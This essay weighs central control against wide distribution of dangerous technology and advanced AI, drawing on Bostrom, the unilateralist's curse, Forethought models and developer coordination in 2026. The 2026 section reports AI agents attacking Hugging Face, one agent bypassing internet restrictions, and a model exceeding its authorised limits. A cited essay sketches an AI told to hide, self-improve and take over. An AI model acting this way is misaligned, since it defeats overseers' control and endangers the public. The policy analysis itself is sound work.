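The second probability is harder to protect. To ensure that elections change decisions as well as leaders, courts and legislatures would need real control over automated armies and police, and the power to tax and regulate the companies that had replaced citizens as the government's main source of revenue.

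Automation would weaken people's leverage in autocracies too, so a weakened democracy might still correct its mistakes sooner than an autocracy. But citizens who want stronger protections would be wise to demand them while the government still needs their work.

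## Are some decisions safer in few hands?

The best reason for putting very dangerous technology under central control is that some mistakes could kill most of the people who would otherwise correct them. Courts, elections and newspapers correct mistakes after they are made, so they are little help against mistakes of this kind. People can argue for central control without believing that rulers are wise, as long as they believe that if enough people can cause a catastrophe, one of them eventually will.

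### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the bomb. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

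Such a weapon would be dangerous even if very few people were willing to misuse it. If one person in a million would blow up a city whatever the punishment, a world of 8 billion people has 8,000 of them, and dissuading half would still leave 4,000. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it was a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. The cult wanted to kill people but lacked the skill, and AI that could supply the skill would remove that protection.

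Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

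He has other dangers in mind besides cheap weapons. If each of two nuclear powers could track the other's missile submarines, both would have a strong reason to strike first. A technology might also carry a risk its inventors overlooked. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

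Stopping all research would be unrealistic and very costly, so Bostrom concludes that general protection would require each state to have policing good enough to stop almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. It would also require a global institution that could make every state cooperate. He imagines people wearing tags with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

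He doesn't recommend the tags. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the government could forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way.

### When the most mistaken person decides

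A catastrophe can happen even if nobody wants one. Suppose that publishing the recipe for a virus would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory with the recipe has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing it. If only one laboratory has the recipe, the chance of publication is 5%. If ten have it and decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and describes it as a counterpart of Condorcet's jury theorem. Adding judges makes the average judgement better, but it also makes the most optimistic judgement more optimistic, and in this case the most optimistic laboratory determines whether the recipe is published.

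One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air, which any of twenty countries could carry out alone. Suppose the plan's true value is −1 and each country's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each country will mistake the plan for a good one about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the twenty goes ahead is about 97%. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined huge areas of farmland.

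The ten laboratories could agree to let one of them decide, perhaps the oldest. This would bring the risk back down to 5%, but everyone would be exposed to that laboratory's errors and biases. If they voted and published only with a majority, at least six would have to be wrong for them to publish by mistake, and the probability of that is about three in a million. Real laboratories share assumptions, so their errors would often coincide and the vote would do less well than this, but it should still usually do better than one laboratory picked arbitrarily.

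They can also reduce the risk without talking to one another if each asks how good the act is likely to be given that nobody else has been willing to do it. In a version of the model where the values of possible acts are spread around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that one of two agents should act only if the act seems worth at least 0.54, and one of four only if it seems worth at least 1. A lone agent would need only a positive estimate.

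The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good. If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council independently and wrongly vetoed a good resolution 5% of the time, 23% of good resolutions would fail. As with hierarchies and polyarchies, the right rule depends on whether blocking a good action or allowing a bad one does more harm.

Many people admire unilateral acts, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of secret documents about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history doesn't clearly show that more conformity would have made things better, though they suspect that people remember the successes best. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. A sensible compromise would be to require agreement mainly for irreversible acts that could be catastrophic. That would cover releasing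 a dangerous virus, but not a leak like Ellsberg's, which embarrassed a government. It also matters who demands the conformity, because a ruler would have stopped Ellsberg whether or not the leak served the public.

### Could everyone safely have very powerful AI?

Seth Herd thinks a secure ruler with loyal AI would probably turn out well, and that giving such AI to everyone would be worse. His argument concerns AI that can invent new weapons or build a smarter AI than itself, not current models, and he thinks that spreading the next generation widely might make the world safer. The power such an AI gives its owner could grow far beyond what it provided at first, whereas the power a gun gives is small and fixed. He doubts that deterrence between many owners would last, because the weapons would keep changing and whoever first used a new one might win outright. His earlier essay *If we solve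 alignment, do we die anyway?* describes an owner telling an AI to hide, build its own factories, underground if necessary, and improve itself until it can take over.

Wide access would be safe only if defence were stronger than attack in every kind of conflict. If there were ten kinds, and defence independently had a 90% chance of being stronger in each, the chance of it being stronger in all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Herd thinks the only other option is to monitor every factory and computer closely, but whoever did the monitoring would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

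His opponent, cousin_it, answers that everyone else's technology improves too. Somebody else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. The largest weapons are also the easiest for a government with better AI to detect. He admits that someone might discover a weapon with no defence, but he thinks the danger from unaccountable rulers is much more certain.

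Defences may exist and still arrive too late. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved at most two days. Moderna then had to test and manufacture the vaccine, and American regulators didn't authorise it until December.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would therefore prepare defences in advance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters, tests that detect new diseases in sewage, and software that programmers can prove to be free of certain flaws. He called this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Clean indoor air protects people from both engineered viruses and ordinary flu, and nobody has to identify the attacker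 or put anyone under surveillance. Buterin also pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves locally.

Bostrom recommends something similar but doesn't think it is enough, because some weapons may remain harder to defend against than to use, however advanced technology becomes. Air filters, for example, can't stop a nuclear explosion. Still, dangers that cheap defences can handle don't require a central authority, so it makes sense to build those defences first, whether or not one accepts Herd's argument.

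### How many people should hold power?

There are many possibilities between one ruler and 8 billion people with superweapons. A Forethought researcher used simple models to ask how many powerful people would be best, considering only the variety of their values. In the main model, a few types of people divide up the resources of space. "Bodhisattvas", named after Buddhist figures who help all beings, have the right values and spend most of their resources on doing good. "Rivals" want the same distant galaxies for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers" are by far the most common and care only about what is nearby. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future has a fraction B / (R + B) of its possible value.

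A single ruler would almost certainly be an easygoer, in which case nobody would put the distant galaxies to good use. Adding people makes it more likely that at least one is a bodhisattva. Once there are many bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more people no longer changes the fraction of galaxies put to good use.

The model then adds "destroyers", rare people who would wreck everything if they could, so the future is worth nothing if even one of them has power. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the chance that 10,000 powerholders include none is 0.999999^10,000, or 99%, but for a million powerholders it is 37%. The table assumes that bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000.

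| Powerholders | Expected value, ignoring destroyers | Chance of no destroyer | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 99% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 37% | 18% |

Powerful people with different views can also challenge one another and jointly fund shared goods that none of them would fund alone. Suppose each values a shared good, such as preventing suffering, only a thousandth as much as a private project. If N people each agree to contribute one unit to the shared good, each gets N / 1,000 units' worth in return, so the deal is worthwhile with more than 1,000 people.

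From these considerations, the researcher estimates that power is best shared among roughly 10,000 to a million people. This range depends on guesses about how common bodhisattvas and destroyers are. The guesses run from one person in four to one in a million for bodhisattvas, and from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million for destroyers. The models also treat powerful people as if they varied as much as randomly chosen humans, although a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. All things considered, the researcher thinks the true optimum is higher than this range.

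The upper limit comes mostly from assuming that a destroyer can act alone and unnoticed, which is the unilateralist's curse again. If the other powerholders could stop 99% of destroyers, a group of a million people would have a 99% chance of containing no successful destroyer. Better enforcement can therefore substitute for having fewer people in power, and the models give no reason to prefer a single ruler.

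### One Western project or several?

Competition can push even careful developers into taking risks. Suppose two firms can each test a new AI system or rush it out. If both test, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, so each expects 50. If only one rushes, it wins the prize but creates a 10% chance of an accident that costs each firm 200. It expects 100 − 20 = 80, and its careful rival expects −20. If both rush, the chance of an accident is 20% and each expects 50 − 40 = 10. Each firm does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and expect 10 instead of 50.

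Governments can face the same problem. Before the first atomic test, American scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1% chance that it would, and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. The merged project would have no Western competitors to race against. By pooling computer chips, it might increase the American lead over China, and a country with a large lead can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous without falling behind. A single project would also have fewer systems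 to protect from spies, and more government help in protecting them.

Each of these benefits could be small. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the West's models. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause. A lead of about seven months, Epoch AI's average for recent years, wouldn't allow a very long pause anyway. Regulation could also reduce racing between separate firms. Competition sometimes improves safety, because firms examine one another's products and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

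The clearest drawback of merging Western projects into one is that it would concentrate power. No other Western firm would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secret loyalties built into a model. The project would also be closer to the president and have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. The government could ban the project from lobbying and let other companies sell access to its models. But that access would last only as long as the policy, whereas competing firms sell access because they need the money. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure and think nobody should be confident of the opposite.

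The stakes would be higher still if AI improved very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could then become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project run jointly by several countries. This would still be a single project, but a president who wanted to take it over would have to overcome the other member countries.

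### What competing developers did in 2026

So far the developers have had to coordinate without a single authority. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the example of the two firms, in which the careful firm loses to the rival that rushes. One company's promise is therefore a weak safeguard, even if it is sincere.

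Developers did pause later in the year. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and a wider pause followed, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

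These pauses show that a company will sometimes give up time and revenue without a legal order. But OpenAI paused after its own systems had caused trouble, and it chose for itself when to restart. Its rivals did not have to wait, and Google announced a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news about the shelved model.

Some executives want the AI industry to slow down together. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). A few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta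 implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. The companies found inspections easier to promise than a slower pace, because a firm can accept inspections alone but slowing down makes sense for it only if the others do too. American competition law may also make it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown without the government's approval.

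On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Meta joined the companies that had supported Amodei. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk little beyond its reputation, and it doesn't bind Chinese developers. A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These could lead to an agreement, but they don't limit anything yet.

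The year's events suggest that competitors can coordinate on precautions that require little sacrifice, and on more demanding ones for a short time after a scare. They give little reason to expect every developer to observe a long pause unless somebody can enforce it.

### A binding rule or a single ruler?

Someone who wants dangerous decisions in few hands may be proposing a binding rule. For example, accountable institutions could forbid laboratories to release AI that can design a pandemic virus, send inspectors to check that they comply, and answer to courts and voters for how they used this power. Other decisions would stay with whoever makes them now. A very different proposal is to let one person or group control the technology and answer to nobody.

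Countries can make binding rules without a single ruler over them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that also binds those who voted against, and they restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and that substitutes were affordable. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

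The argument about races supports only a rule that binds every competitor. If the law requires two firms to test, each can expect 50 without anyone owning both, and a ruler who took them over would still be racing against foreign rulers. The unilateralist's curse also favours a rule, in this case that the group must vote before anyone acts, because a vote protects people from the errors of a single decider as well as from the most reckless member of a group.

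Bostrom's argument is less clear-cut, because it is compatible with an unaccountable ruler but is not a reason to prefer one. The policing he describes is for acts that more than 99% of people condemn, so a government could do it and still face elections. But he also notes that one superpower able to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency would be enough to survive a black ball.

Herd comes closest to supporting the ruler, since he thinks that the fewer people control the first very powerful AI, the less likely they are to fight over it. But he also thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and much better still if a democratic process directed it. He estimates a 1–10% chance that the person in control is truly horrible. That risk may be preferable to letting millions of people have superweapons, but it looks worse than a rule that keeps the weapons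 from everyone, including the ruler.

Some people who take these dangers seriously want rules that no single person controls. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he would prefer a future in which countries agree to limit AI development and verify the limits through the hardware. The values of the most powerful systems would be chosen through democratic processes. He gives humanity a 25–30% chance of achieving this future.

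In 2025 Buterin, an advocate of decentralised defence, suggested that advanced AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so none of the bodies could shut down a rival country's chips while sparing its friends'. This would allow a worldwide pause without a world ruler. But any one of the three could impose a pause, and if each wrongly and independently refused 5% of the time, the chips would be off for about one week in seven. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut this to less than one week in a hundred, though two bodies could then keep the chips running over the third's objection.

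An institution strong enough to enforce such a rule could also become the unaccountable ruler that people fear. The risk depends partly on how much the institution has to monitor. Inspectors who may enter only the largest data centres would learn almost nothing about anyone's politics, while Bostrom's tags would record everything an opposition leader said. Limiting inspections to those sites will work only as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre.
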